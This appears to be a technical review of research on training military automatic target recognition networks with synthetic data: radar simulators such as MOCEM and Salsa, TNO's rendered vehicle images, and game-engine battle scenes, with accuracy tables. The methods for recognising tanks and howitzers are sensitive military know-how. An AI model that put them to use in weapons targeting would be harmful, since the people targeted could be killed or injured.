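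The vehicle models contain the kind of errors that an army would make when modelling an opponent's vehicle. The bulldozer is 30 cm too long, and its blade is raised, although the real one rested on the ground during the measurements. The T-62's turret has the wrong shape. The ZIL-131 truck lacks its front winch and rear bumper. The BTR-60's rear spoilers are too high, which creates corner reflections that the real vehicle does not produce. The real ZSU-23-4 had a log strapped to its back, which the simulation treats as metal.

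The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for the same type of network in three settings. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly in the way most likely to confuse the network. The two right-hand columns include the random shifts.

| Remedies | Original SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE | Internet models, MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 38.5 | 43.1 |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3 | 56.3 | 30.0 |
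| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| All three | 89.5 | 66.1 | 36.9 |

Noise and dropout, which greatly helped networks trained on SAMPLE, worsened the networks trained on simulations of vehicle models from the internet. A likely reason is that noise forces a network to rely on the strongest echoes. Those echoes are roughly right in SAMPLE, but many are wrong in a simulation with the wrong turret and a misplaced fuel barrel. All the networks learned their synthetic training images well, so a developer without measured images would have had no warning that noise and dropout had made the networks worse.

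### How MOCEM and Salsa compute an echo

The team made those images with MOCEM, which Scalian has developed for the DGA for more than twenty years. MOCEM searches the surfaces of a 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates, dihedrals (two surfaces meeting at a right angle) and trihedrals (three surfaces, like the inside corner of a box). It calculates the echo of each shape from a formula and produces a list of thousands of reflectors with their positions and sizes. Because the search covers every surface exactly, it doesn't miss small parts. However, it leaves out reflections that don't fit its catalogue of shapes, and it normally follows a pulse through at most three bounces.

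Salsa, a newer simulator from the same company, has no catalogue. It uses the shooting and bouncing rays method, and in the team's comparison of the two programs it followed each ray through up to five bounces. Any combination of surfaces can therefore produce an echo, but the rays can miss a small part by passing on either side of it.

Both programs save time by calculating the reflections from a single radar position, at the middle of the flight path, and placing them directly on an image grid. A fuller simulation would compute hundreds or thousands of pulses along the path. The faster method leaves out effects that build up as the aircraft moves, such as one part of the vehicle disappearing behind another. MOCEM takes a few minutes per image, and the 2022 set took two weeks on two ordinary computers. Salsa runs on a graphics card and can produce a set of the same size in about seven minutes.

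### The training method, ADASCA

ADASCA, the team's training method, starts from an idealised image that contains only the vehicle's reflections, as sharp points. A program makes a new version of this image each time the network trains on it. The program picks the radar's resolution at random from about 20 to 35 cm. It also picks the strength of the background clutter at random, from a range whose maximum is about 30 times its minimum, because nobody can know in advance what ground a vehicle will stand on. It varies the graininess of the clutter, the sensor's electronic noise and the vehicle's position, then blurs the points as a radar of the chosen resolution would.

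Kim and colleagues' randomization, which worked well on SAMPLE, left the vehicle's brightness unchanged. The 2022 and 2025 versions of ADASCA alter the vehicle too, randomly deleting half of its brightest points so the network cannot depend on any single strong reflection that the 3D model may get wrong.

Next comes the adversarial step. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the network's error would grow if that pixel were slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient *g*. The program then changes the image *x* in the direction that raises the error fastest:

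$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of *g* fixes the total size of the change at ε, which the team set to 2. The network must learn to name the vehicle correctly despite the change. If it relies on a faint quirk of the simulator, a small change to the right pixels will make its answer wrong, so training will push it towards cues that are harder to disrupt. Inkawhich and colleagues had searched for the worst change in 50 small steps, but the French team got better results with a single step, which is also much faster.

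Finally, ADASCA averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, ten in 2022 and five in later work. Each network also processes 20 copies of the test image with the vehicle in slightly different positions. Camus and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing the parts one after another, so each row of this table also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

| Version of the method | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
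|---|---|
| Complete | 75.3% |
| Without shifted copies of the test image | 74.2% |
| Without averaging over networks | 73.4% |
| With a smaller network | 66.7% |
| Without adversarial training | 50.5% |
| Without randomized clutter, noise and resolution | 43.1% |
| Without random positions | 23.5% |

Adversarial training added 16 points, randomizing the conditions added at least seven, and averaging added only about two. The 43.1 per cent in the table assumes that the developer happened to pick the best of four fixed clutter levels, which was close to the real average. Randomization did better than even this best level, and with the worst level accuracy was 25.5 per cent.

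Simulating more headings also helped. In a smaller test with five vehicle types, a simplified ADASCA scored 64 per cent when trained on 386 MOCEM images at roughly SAMPLE's angles, and 79 per cent when trained on all 2,215 MOCEM images from the same range of headings. The best of the older methods, trained on SAMPLE's own synthetic images of those five types, scored 55 per cent.

### Comparison with training on measured images

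Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score 95 to 99 per cent on this test, far above ADASCA's 75, but the same individual vehicles appear in their training and test images. Camus and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, which used a network from 2015, with only one T-72 and one BMP-2 in the training data. The network identified 93 per cent of images of the T-72 it had trained on, but only 72 per cent of images of the other T-72s. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80 and 68 per cent. ADASCA, which was trained without measured images, scored 77 per cent on the T-72s and 80 per cent on the BMP-2s.

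On these two types, training on rough simulations prepared a network for an unfamiliar vehicle slightly better than training on real images of a different vehicle of the same type. But simulation had an advantage in this comparison, because the network trained on measured images was simple and used none of ADASCA's randomization, adversarial training or averaging. With those methods, the measured images might well give the better result.

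### Combining two simulators

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* compares networks trained with ADASCA on the output of two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. Both simulators used the same 3D models and materials, and the networks were tested on the same 3,203 measured images.

| Synthetic training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
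| Both | 87.9% |

MOCEM's score had risen since 2022 because ADASCA now places reflections on a finer grid before blurring them, so a reflector between two pixels ends up in the right place. Salsa still scored almost six points higher, although the two simulators share most of their physics. The choice of simulator therefore affects accuracy even when the vehicles, materials and training method stay the same.

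The researchers combined the simulators because they expected the errors to offset each other. MOCEM omits reflections that fit none of its shapes, and Salsa can miss small parts. When the two simulated versions of a BMP-2 image were compared with the measured one, MOCEM was closer in one area and Salsa in another. The two versions of each vehicle agree mostly where both simulators are right, so a network trained on both should rely less on the mistakes of either.

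This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gain over Salsa alone is 1.6 points, or 50 test images. In 2022, averages over different groups of ten networks trained in the same way ranged from 74.4 to 76.2 per cent, so a difference of this size could be partly chance. The combined set also contains more images than either set alone, which might itself help a little.

About a third of the remaining errors are confusions between two similar tanks, the T-62 and the T-72. The combined networks mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the T-62, and counting the two tanks as one class raises overall accuracy to 92 per cent. The networks correctly identified the bulldozer, which looks like nothing else in the set, 99 per cent of the time despite its misplaced blade. The test included no vehicles from outside the ten known types.

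Researchers have tested their methods on one public test set for years and may have unintentionally fitted them to it. The team therefore repeated the study on another set of measured images, with different vehicles, a different radar and different viewing angles. The people who made the synthetic images and trained the networks had never seen the test data. The team reports similar results but gives no figures. An independent group with access to the data could confirm or refute these results, since so far the company that builds the simulators has also run the tests.

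The researchers conclude that real images are more useful for adjusting a simulation and checking the finished network than for training, but they did not compare these uses experimentally. On SAMPLE, adding 40 measured images to the training set raised accuracy by about 35 points, though those images showed the same individual vehicles as the test set. Using real images to correct the 3D models would also bring the simulation closer to the careful matching that they criticise in SAMPLE.

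### Reflections between the vehicle and the ground

Part of a vehicle's radar echo comes from pulses that hit the ground, bounce onto the hull and return to the radar, with the ground and the side of the hull acting as a corner. The team studied these reflections in August 2026 in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, using the same ten internet models as before.

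They first looked for the coarsest simulation that would still work. Accuracy on the measured images hardly changed between one ray per square millimetre and one per square centimetre, where it peaked at 85 per cent. The time to simulate all 21,600 images fell from seven hours to seven minutes over the same range. With rays further apart, accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent at a spacing of about 3 cm, 79.5 per cent at 10 cm, and 42 per cent at 32 cm, which is about the size of the smallest detail the MSTAR radar can resolve.

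The team then simulated the whole set with different kinds of ground. In the table, height is the typical deviation of the surface from its average level, and width is roughly the distance over which the surface level stays similar. Each accuracy is the average across three networks tested on measured images.

| Simulated ground | Height | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | – | – | 77.9% |
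| Perfectly flat | 0 | – | 79.4% |
| Smooth, such as tarmac | 0.4 cm | 12 cm | 84.5% |
| Short grass | 0.8 cm | 12 cm | 85.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 1.2 cm | 12 cm | 86.4% |
| Gently undulating | 1 cm | 30 cm | 82.3% |
| Rolling | 2 cm | 30 cm | 83.4% |
| Moderately rugged | 3 cm | 30 cm | 85.1% |
| Strongly undulating | 4.5 cm | 30 cm | 85.6% |
| Highly rugged | 6 cm | 30 cm | 85.5% |
| Extremely rough | 8 cm | 30 cm | 85.9% |

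Adding 4 mm bumps to the simulated ground improved accuracy by five points over perfectly flat ground, which was barely better than leaving out ground reflections. A flat surface behaves like a mirror and sends unnaturally strong echoes in particular directions. Even slight roughness breaks up these echoes, as real soil does. Narrow bumps also worked better than wide ones with the same average slope. For example, accuracy was two points higher with short grass than with rolling ground. Soil moisture made little difference.

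These experiments help to show which parts of a simulation need high fidelity. The team could fire a hundredth of the rays without losing accuracy, but leaving out the bounce from the ground lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points. It used the time it saved to add variation. In less than four hours, Salsa produced 648,000 images, with 30 combinations of surface and soil for every view of every vehicle.

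In the last experiment, the program chose one of the nine rough surfaces at random each time the network saw an image. Single networks trained this way averaged 86.5 per cent, as good as those trained on the best individual surface, and averaging the outputs of five networks gave 87 per cent. The developer did not need to know which surface was the right one, whereas training on a single badly chosen surface could have lowered the score by four points.

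### How far the result extends to other terrain

The measured images can't show whether these networks would cope with a change of ground because, as far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the collection covered three grasslands but that most of the public images come from one location. The evidence that the networks tolerate varied ground therefore comes from tests with simulated images. The measured result supports the narrower claim that training on many surfaces does no harm when the real surface is a single unknown one.

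The single field also distorts comparisons with networks trained on measured data. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every measured MSTAR image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, because each vehicle stood on the same patch of the field in the training and test images. ADASCA's networks cannot use this cue because their training backgrounds are random. However, a high score does not depend on recognising the field, since accuracy was 98.5 per cent when Shaya showed the network only a square around the vehicle, which still included a little ground. Most of the 11-point gap between ADASCA and training on measured images therefore has some other cause, and the mismatched 3D models are the obvious candidate.

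Experiments with measured images suggest that a change of scenery is far harder for networks to handle than a change in the size of bumps. Liu and colleagues took radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Ten networks scored between 76 and 96 per cent when the training and test images came from the same scenes. They scored between 13 and 34 per cent when they were trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. Trees and buildings hid parts of the vehicles, cast shadows over them and added their own echoes. The training scenes also covered headings only every 30 degrees, which may account for part of the drop.

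In Shaya's version of this test, accuracy fell from 97 per cent on the training scenes to 23 per cent on the new ones. Hiding everything outside a square around the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes only to 31 per cent, so the square itself must also look different in a new place. Salsa's bumpy surfaces imitate one cause of this difference, the changed reflections between hull and ground, but they include no trees, walls or parked cars. The French team plans to add trees and bushes, turn the turrets, and fit and remove fuel tanks.

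Simulation has a clearer advantage in covering viewing angles. Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training images differed from the test images by 15 degrees of elevation, and 26 per cent when they differed by 45. Accuracy was even lower for vehicle types that lacked training images at the test angle when most other types had them, because the network tended to mistake them for one of the types it had seen from that angle. An air force with full radar records of its own vehicles but patchy records of an opponent's would have this problem. A simulator can produce images of every type at every angle, but published tests of the French networks have so far involved a difference of only one degree between training and test images.

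### Simulated vehicles in real radar scenes

All the experiments so far start with a small image of a single vehicle. To learn to find vehicles in a large scene, a network needs training scenes that contain vehicles, but the large MSTAR landscapes contain none. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) therefore inserted vehicles simulated with MOCEM into the measured landscapes.

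Their program picks a landscape and one to three vehicles, varies the vehicles much as ADASCA does, and places them anywhere, even on top of buildings or forest. It cuts each vehicle's shadow out of the landscape, fills the hole with sensor noise, blurs it as the radar would, and then adds the vehicle's echoes. The team trained two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find vehicles without identifying their type, using 160 landscapes for training and 20 others for testing.

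The researchers prepared four test sets, two of which check whether the detectors had learned to spot signs of insertion instead of the vehicle. For one, they joined small measured images into a patchwork, so every vehicle stayed on its original ground. For the other, they inserted a simulated house and a simulated tree in the same way as the vehicles, and a good detector should ignore both. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, at overlap thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50.

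| Test scenes | Faster R-CNN, 0.25 | Faster R-CNN, 0.50 | RetinaNet, 0.25 | RetinaNet, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles in measured landscapes | 83.4 | 36.4 | 88.1 | 83.5 |
| Measured vehicles in measured landscapes | 89.3 | 49.2 | 91.4 | 83.2 |
| Patchwork of measured images | 98.3 | 54.4 | 85.1 | 73.3 |
| Simulated house and tree (low is good) | 9.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.01 |

The team added the lenient threshold of 0.25 because the vehicles are so small that a slightly misplaced box fails the usual one. Faster R-CNN's scores nearly double at the lenient threshold because it found most vehicles but drew its boxes imprecisely.

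Both detectors did about as well on measured vehicles as on simulated ones, or better, so the simulated echoes were good enough for this task. They also largely ignored the house and the tree, which suggests they were not simply detecting signs of pasting. The patchwork has no trees or buildings to cause confusion, so it should be the easier test, as it was for Faster R-CNN. But RetinaNet's score at the 0.50 threshold fell by ten points. It may have relied partly on signs of pasting, although the joins between the small images could also have lowered its score.

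Houses and trees look little like tanks on radar, so a detector could reject them and still report any vehicle, military or civilian. Inserting simulated civilian lorries would have been a more demanding test. The researchers also had to assemble every test scene themselves. For scenes with measured vehicles, they used another network, trained on MOCEM data, to cut the vehicles out of their original images. The detectors have therefore not been tested on radar images of a tank that was actually standing under trees.

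## Rendered vehicles tested on real photographs in the Netherlands

Photographs are easier to imitate than radar images, because graphics programs already compute how light reflects from a surface. In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, the Dutch research organisation TNO trained detectors on rendered pictures of military vehicles and tested them on real photographs from the web. The detectors did well when the vehicles looked very different, but did badly when several looked alike, until the team added a few real photographs to the training set.

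### How TNO renders a vehicle

The team puts a 3D model of a vehicle into Blender and surrounds it with a panoramic photograph, like a picture on the inside of a distant sphere. Each panorama includes a light source, usually at the sun's position, so light falls on the vehicle from the matching direction. The background shows a real place, but it is always behind the vehicle, so no bush or wall in it ever covers part of the vehicle.

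For each picture, the program picks one of 100 panoramas and places the virtual camera 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle, favouring shorter distances. It turns the vehicle to any heading, tilts it slightly, and chooses among three or four surface textures and up to seven subtypes. Half of the pictures show the vehicle in its standard configuration and half in a random one. The usual training set has 800 pictures of each vehicle type.

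Most of the experiments used Mask R-CNN, a detector that draws a box around each vehicle and traces its outline. TNO built it on a transformer, a network design that Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues found useful for training on synthetic images (*Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, 2024). Heslinga and colleagues explain that transformers respond more to shape and less to texture than older designs do, which helps when rendered surfaces look wrong.

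The detector had already trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, before TNO trained it on rendered vehicles. TNO's "simulated data only" results therefore come from a network that has also learned from many real photographs, though not from labelled examples of these vehicle types.

### Removing one kind of variation at a time

Eker, Heslinga and colleagues reported the first experiment in *The effect of simulation variety on a deep learning-based military vehicle detector* (October 2023). It used four vehicles that are easy to tell apart: the Fennek scout car, the Boxer armoured personnel carrier, the Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer and a DAF truck. After training on the full rendered set, the detector scored an mAP of 76 and an mAP50 of 95 on real photographs.

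The researchers then cut back one setting at a time, leaving the others as they were, and trained new detectors on the poorer sets.

| Setting | Full set | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per vehicle type | 800 | 100 |
| Panoramas | 100 | 4 |
| Surface textures | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Subtypes | up to 7 | 1 |
| Configuration | half standard, half random | standard only |
| Tilt | slight | none |
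| Heading | any | 4 directions |
| Camera distance | 10 to 100 metres | 3 fixed distances |

Every cut lowered the mAP, so each kind of variation contributes something. But the results are a poor guide to which kind a team should prioritize, because the cuts were not equally severe. For example, the researchers removed 96 of the 100 panoramas but only two or three textures.

Heslinga and colleagues repeated each test three times with newly rendered pictures. The scores barely changed between repeats, except when each vehicle type had only one subtype. They attribute that variation to the uneven quality of the 3D models. One bad model does limited harm when a training set mixes several versions of a vehicle, but with a single version, as when an army has only one rough model of an opponent's vehicle, the scores depend on the quality of that model.

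### Fifteen vehicle types and a few photographs

*Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, June 2024) extended the task to 15 vehicle types. These included four armoured personnel carriers, three howitzers and four tracked vehicles that the team classed as battle tanks (the Leopard, M1 Abrams, T-90 and CV90). The Dutch defence ministry supplied the 3D models. The team collected 959 photographs from the web and set aside 449 for testing, 21 to 50 per type.

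TNO trained some detectors on rendered pictures alone, some on 2, 8 or 24 real photographs per vehicle type, and some on both. Real photographs made up half of each mixed training set. To balance 800 rendered pictures of a vehicle with two photographs, the team repeated each photograph 400 times, with random changes to its colours, size and framing. Raeker and colleagues had trained their radar network on synthetic images first and measured ones afterwards, but mixing synthetic and real images from the start worked better in TNO's preliminary tests.

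The researchers also rendered a low-variation set of the same size. It combined nearly all the reductions in variation from the table above but kept every subtype, because using single subtypes had caused problems earlier. The next table gives Mask R-CNN's mAP on the test photographs.

| Real photographs per type | No rendered pictures | Low-variation set | Full-variation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 19.2 | 33.8 |
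| 2 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 55.9 |
| 8 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| 24 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

Trained only on rendered images, the detector scored less than half of what the four-type detector had reached, which Heslinga and colleagues consider too low for meaningful use. It mostly missed vehicles or misidentified them. Badly placed boxes explain little of the low score, since even mAP50, which counts loosely placed boxes as correct, was only 41.1. The researchers suspect that the simulation lacks the small visual differences that distinguish one howitzer or troop carrier from another.

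Adding just 30 photographs, two per type, to the rendered pictures raised the score by 22 points to 55.9. The photographs alone gave only 27.2, so the combined score was not far short of the sum of the two separate scores. The network must therefore have learned largely different things from the rendered pictures and the photographs. The detector was still far from usable for some vehicles. Adding the rendered pictures to the two photographs per type raised the share of Leopards it identified correctly from 3 to only 26 per cent.

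The rendered images replaced about two-thirds of the photographs or more. The full rendered set plus two photographs per vehicle type did as well as eight photographs alone, and the rendered set plus eight came within about three points of 24 alone. But when 24 photographs of each vehicle were available, adding 12,000 rendered images improved the result by only four points, and adding the low-variation images didn't improve it at all. Rendering is therefore most useful for vehicles with very few photographs.

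The scores with two photographs depend heavily on which two are used. The team used different photographs in each of its three repeats, and the detectors were biased towards different vehicle types each time. The standard deviation across repeats was about 3 points with two photographs and about 1 point or less with 24.

### Better detectors did not close the gap

Heslinga and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with Grounding DINO, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks). It had been trained on large collections of images and text to match words with regions of a picture. The table gives its mAP.

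| Real photographs per type | No rendered pictures | Low-variation set | Full-variation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 23.3 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 44.5 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| 24 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 |

With 24 photographs per type and the full rendered set, Grounding DINO scored 90.1, about 14 points more than Mask R-CNN. Much of that lead came from drawing tighter boxes. On mAP50, it led by only five points (94.7 against 89.4). With two photographs and the full rendered set, Mask R-CNN led by more than 13 points on mAP50. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including that Grounding DINO has too many adjustable parameters for so few examples and that Mask R-CNN also learned from traced outlines of the vehicles.

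Trained only on rendered pictures, the two detectors scored almost the same, 33.7 and 33.8. Those scores were 38 points lower for Mask R-CNN and 52 points lower for Grounding DINO than when each was trained on 24 photographs per type. Grounding DINO learned more than Mask R-CNN from the photographs but no more from the rendered pictures, which suggests that the pictures themselves limited both detectors.

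In April 2026, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues used the same test photographs in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, a study mainly of images from generative models. They also trained a newer detector, RF-DETR, on 150 of TNO's rendered pictures per vehicle type. It scored an mAP50 of 26.6, below both of the 2024 detectors, although it had fewer pictures to learn from.

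Adding the rendered pictures to real photographs again helped, though again by less when there were more photographs. The mAP50 rose from 62.9 to 77.8 with eight photographs per type and from 83.1 to 87.9 with 24. The team used another 150 real photographs, ten per type, to choose the best version of each network during training, so even its result for rendered pictures alone relied on more real photographs than the eight-photograph training set contained.

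### How detailed the 3D models must be

A 3D model's surface consists of flat polygons, and more polygons allow finer detail. TNO's model of the T-90 tank has 12,261, while its model of the M109 howitzer has only 625. The team noticed that detectors trained on the rendered pictures were far better at recognising the vehicles with detailed models. The detectors identified some types correctly 85 per cent of the time and others never.

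*Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, November 2024) tested whether making the models equally simple would help. A program first removed thin parts that only some models had, such as antennas and small mirrors. It then rebuilt each surface on a regular grid and merged polygons until about 1,000 remained. "Light" simplification used a fine grid, and "heavy" simplification used one twice as coarse. As simplification increased, the T-90's smoke grenade launchers became a plain block with a picture of launchers on its surface.

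In two further versions, the team simplified only the models that originally had more than 1,000 polygons. For each version, it rendered 400 pictures per type and trained each detector six times. The table gives the average mAP on real photographs.

| 3D models | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| All simplified, light | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| Only detailed ones simplified, light | 31.3 | 32.2 |
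| All simplified, heavy | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Only detailed ones simplified, heavy | 28.6 | 31.0 |

Simplification lowered scores by three to six points. The losses are clear for Mask R-CNN, whose scores varied little between runs. Grounding DINO's scores had a standard deviation of two to three points, so the differences among its four simplified versions may be due to chance.

The errors did become more even across vehicles. With the original 3D models, Grounding DINO predicted the T-90, Fennek, Boxer, Scania and DAF far too often, and four of these five had detailed models. When the team simplified only the detailed models, accuracy fell for those vehicles and rose for those whose models were already crude.

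This pattern would arise if the network learned to identify vehicles by how detailed they look. In the rendered pictures, the M109 always looks crude and the T-90 always looks intricate. Real vehicles are all intricate, so the network would tend to mistake a real M109 for a vehicle whose model was detailed. Eker and colleagues describe the bias but don't offer this explanation. They caution that polygon count may not be the decisive factor, since texture quality or shape accuracy could matter more. They recommend adding detail to the crude models instead of removing it from the good ones.

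The baseline scores in this study are about a point higher than those from June 2024, although the team used half as many rendered pictures. Beyond 400 pictures per type, adding more from the same simulator apparently makes no difference.

### Variation against fidelity

On these numbers, variation matters more than detail. Mask R-CNN lost 15 points and Grounding DINO 10 with the low-variation set instead of the full-variation set, while each lost about five when every vehicle model was heavily simplified. But the comparison is biased towards variation, because the low-variation set combined several drastic cuts, while the simplification affected only one aspect of fidelity and could do little damage to models that were already crude. It also measures only the harm from making the vehicle models worse, not the benefit of making them better, which is what a developer needs to know.

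TNO's researchers have drawn different lessons. Eker and colleagues conclude that every model should have higher fidelity, citing research in which detailed, realistic images transferred better to real scenes. In their 2026 review, Hofmeijer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Eker study, put more weight on variation.

The two views are compatible if the answer depends on how similar the vehicles are. Varied images from this pipeline were enough to train detectors to distinguish a truck from a howitzer, with an mAP50 of 95. But the detectors often confused a Patria troop carrier with a Fuchs. To tell these apart, a network needs to learn the shapes that differ between them, and if the 3D models lack those shapes, adding more backgrounds won't help. It probably makes sense to add the easier kinds of variation first, such as headings and panoramas, and then to model the features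 that separate similar vehicles. Confirming that the second step helps would require improving the crude models and retraining the detectors.

### Why a few real photographs help so much

Hofmeijer and colleagues call this an important open question and list several possible explanations. One is that a network that relies on an artefact of the renderer makes mistakes on real photographs, and training then pushes it towards other cues. Half of the images in TNO's mixed training sets were real, so even two photographs per type could strongly influence the network.

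Another possible explanation is based on how a detector's layers differ. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones combine these into objects. If training on rendered images works well enough for the early layers and causes errors only in the later ones, a few photographs might be enough to correct those errors. Relearning the simple features would take far more images.

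The evidence for this comes from street scenes. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) trained one detector on real driving photographs and others on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. On real photographs, the detector trained on real images scored an mAP50 of 43, while those trained on game images scored about 12, although they scored 89 on game images.

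The researchers then ran 200 real photographs through the networks and compared the responses layer by layer. Their measure is close to 1 when photographs that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other, and close to 0 when the responses are unrelated. It was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers but between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that produce the final boxes and names. In one version, the team kept the first 75 layers unchanged from earlier training on real photographs and trained only the rest on game images. That detector also scored about 12, so keeping the early layers did not help, which is consistent with the problem arising in later layers.

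However, all the networks started with the same early layers, trained on the same real photographs, so some of the similarity was there from the beginning. The real and game images also showed different streets and traffic, so realism was not the only difference between them. Ljungqvist and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of real photographs might produce a similar pattern. They studied only one detector design and, to save memory, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels for the comparison. They also did not test whether adding a few real images repairs the later layers, which is the question that matters most here.

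More simply, the simulation may get the camera or the scene wrong, or the rendered vehicles may differ systematically from real ones in their "signatures", meaning how they appear to the sensor. TNO's 625-polygon model of an M109 lacks hundreds of details that a photograph shows. The network may simply be learning what the vehicle looks like.

Heslinga and colleagues at TNO trained Mask R-CNN on rendered images and 24 real photographs per vehicle type, then plotted the internal features it computed for both kinds of image. The rendered and real images formed clearly separate groups, yet the detector scored 76.2 on the real ones. This suggests that a network can work well on real images while still distinguishing them from rendered ones, which counts against the idea that real photographs help by making the network treat both kinds alike. However, such plots reduce many dimensions to two and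 can exaggerate a separation.

The source of the photographs may also inflate the effect. TNO's training and test photographs come from the same collection of web images, so they probably have similar framing, distances and viewing angles. The network could have learned some of these similarities from the two photographs per type, as well as the look of the vehicle. A similar doubt applies to the few measured training images in the SAMPLE experiments.

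A fairly simple experiment could help separate these explanations by adding real photographs of military vehicles outside the 15 types to the rendered pictures. Those photographs should also help if the main benefit comes from correcting general faults of the renderer or the camera model, but they should help very little if it comes from showing the true appearance of each vehicle.

### Close-ups and battlefield views

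Fokkinga and colleagues note that the test photographs are mostly close-ups, in which the vehicle is large and easy to find. In their experiments, mAP was only 2.4 to 6.6 points below mAP50, an unusually small difference, because boxes around large objects are easy to place. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a detector identifies the type of a vehicle in plain view. The team collected the photographs because they show one of the 15 types, so the scores are a poor measure of false alarms in empty countryside or among civilian lorries.

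Distance changes the task a great deal because a vehicle farther away spans fewer pixels. In a 1,000-pixel-wide picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side spans about 600 pixels at 10 metres, 60 at 100 metres and 6 at a kilometre. At 6 pixels, the grenade launchers and hull shapes that TNO's 3D models need for telling similar vehicles apart are no longer visible. Haze, camera blur and vegetation would matter much more. In 2024, Heslinga and colleagues named distant and camouflaged vehicles and bad weather as subjects for further research, and in 2026 Fokkinga and colleagues still listed small, distant objects and cluttered scenes as future work.

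## Game-engine battle scenes tested on web photographs

TNO's program placed a single vehicle in front of a photograph. A game engine such as Unreal Engine builds the whole scene in 3D, so a tank can stand half hidden in a wood with soldiers around it. In *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025), from the Korean university KAIST and the arms maker LIG Nex1, trained detectors on such scenes and tested them on real photographs from the web. A detector trained only on the game-engine images almost completely failed, with an mAP of 5.8. Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), from the US Army's academy at West Point, reported in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* that adding similar images to real ones improved a tank detector by roughly 10 per cent.

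### What a game engine provides

Kim, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *AMOD*, used the military game Arma 3 to make 73,920 aerial images. Their program labels each vehicle by projecting the corners of its 3D box in the game onto the image. They chose a finished game because Unreal Engine and Unity often require developers to build or license models of military equipment and terrain, while Arma 3 already contained 513 suitable models. But a finished game limits what developers can simulate. Arma 3's shadows largely disappear when the virtual camera rises above 120 metres, and its visible-light images at night are usually black.

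Game images still look different from photographs, even in Unreal Engine 5, according to *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026). Pasios tried to reduce the difference with a general image-editing network that made shapes and materials more realistic, and a second network trained to imitate a particular collection of real street photographs. The second network brought the images closer to the real ones in three of four comparisons, and using both networks worked best in all four. Matching the look of the real data may therefore matter more than general realism. However, Pasios measured only how similar the images were and did not train a detector on them.

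### The Korean dataset

Jeong and colleagues took 3D models from Unreal's online marketplace, including a T-72 tank, an M777 howitzer and several helicopters. They placed these in ready-made landscapes, such as forests, a city park and a Mediterranean island, and recoloured some objects to blend into the background. They then steered a virtual camera through the scenes by hand and deleted frames in which an object was extremely small or unrecognisable. This left 5,996 images with 14,944 labelled objects in six classes.

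No public collection of real photographs covered all six classes, so the team took one dataset for each class from Roboflow, a website where users share labelled images. They used 600 photographs for training and 174 for testing. The table shows how one detector, Faster R-CNN, performed on the test photographs. The class scores are average precision at the strict thresholds used for mAP.

| Class | Synthetic objects | Real test objects | Trained on synthetic | Trained on real | Synthetic, then real |
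|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 695 | 28 | 0.3 | 45.7 | 41.3 |
| Drone | 2,379 | 38 | 8.2 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Helicopter | 3,473 | 48 | 3.1 | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Soldier | 3,024 | 317 | 3.3 | 18.4 | 29.1 |
| Tank | 2,811 | 40 | 2.9 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Vehicle | 2,562 | 43 | 16.9 | 48.5 | 56.0 |
| **mAP** | | | 5.8 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| **mAP50** | | | 15.3 | 80.4 | 80.1 |

The detector scored 40 points lower in mAP and 65 points lower in mAP50 than one trained on real images. With an mAP50 that low, it must have missed or misclassified most of the objects.

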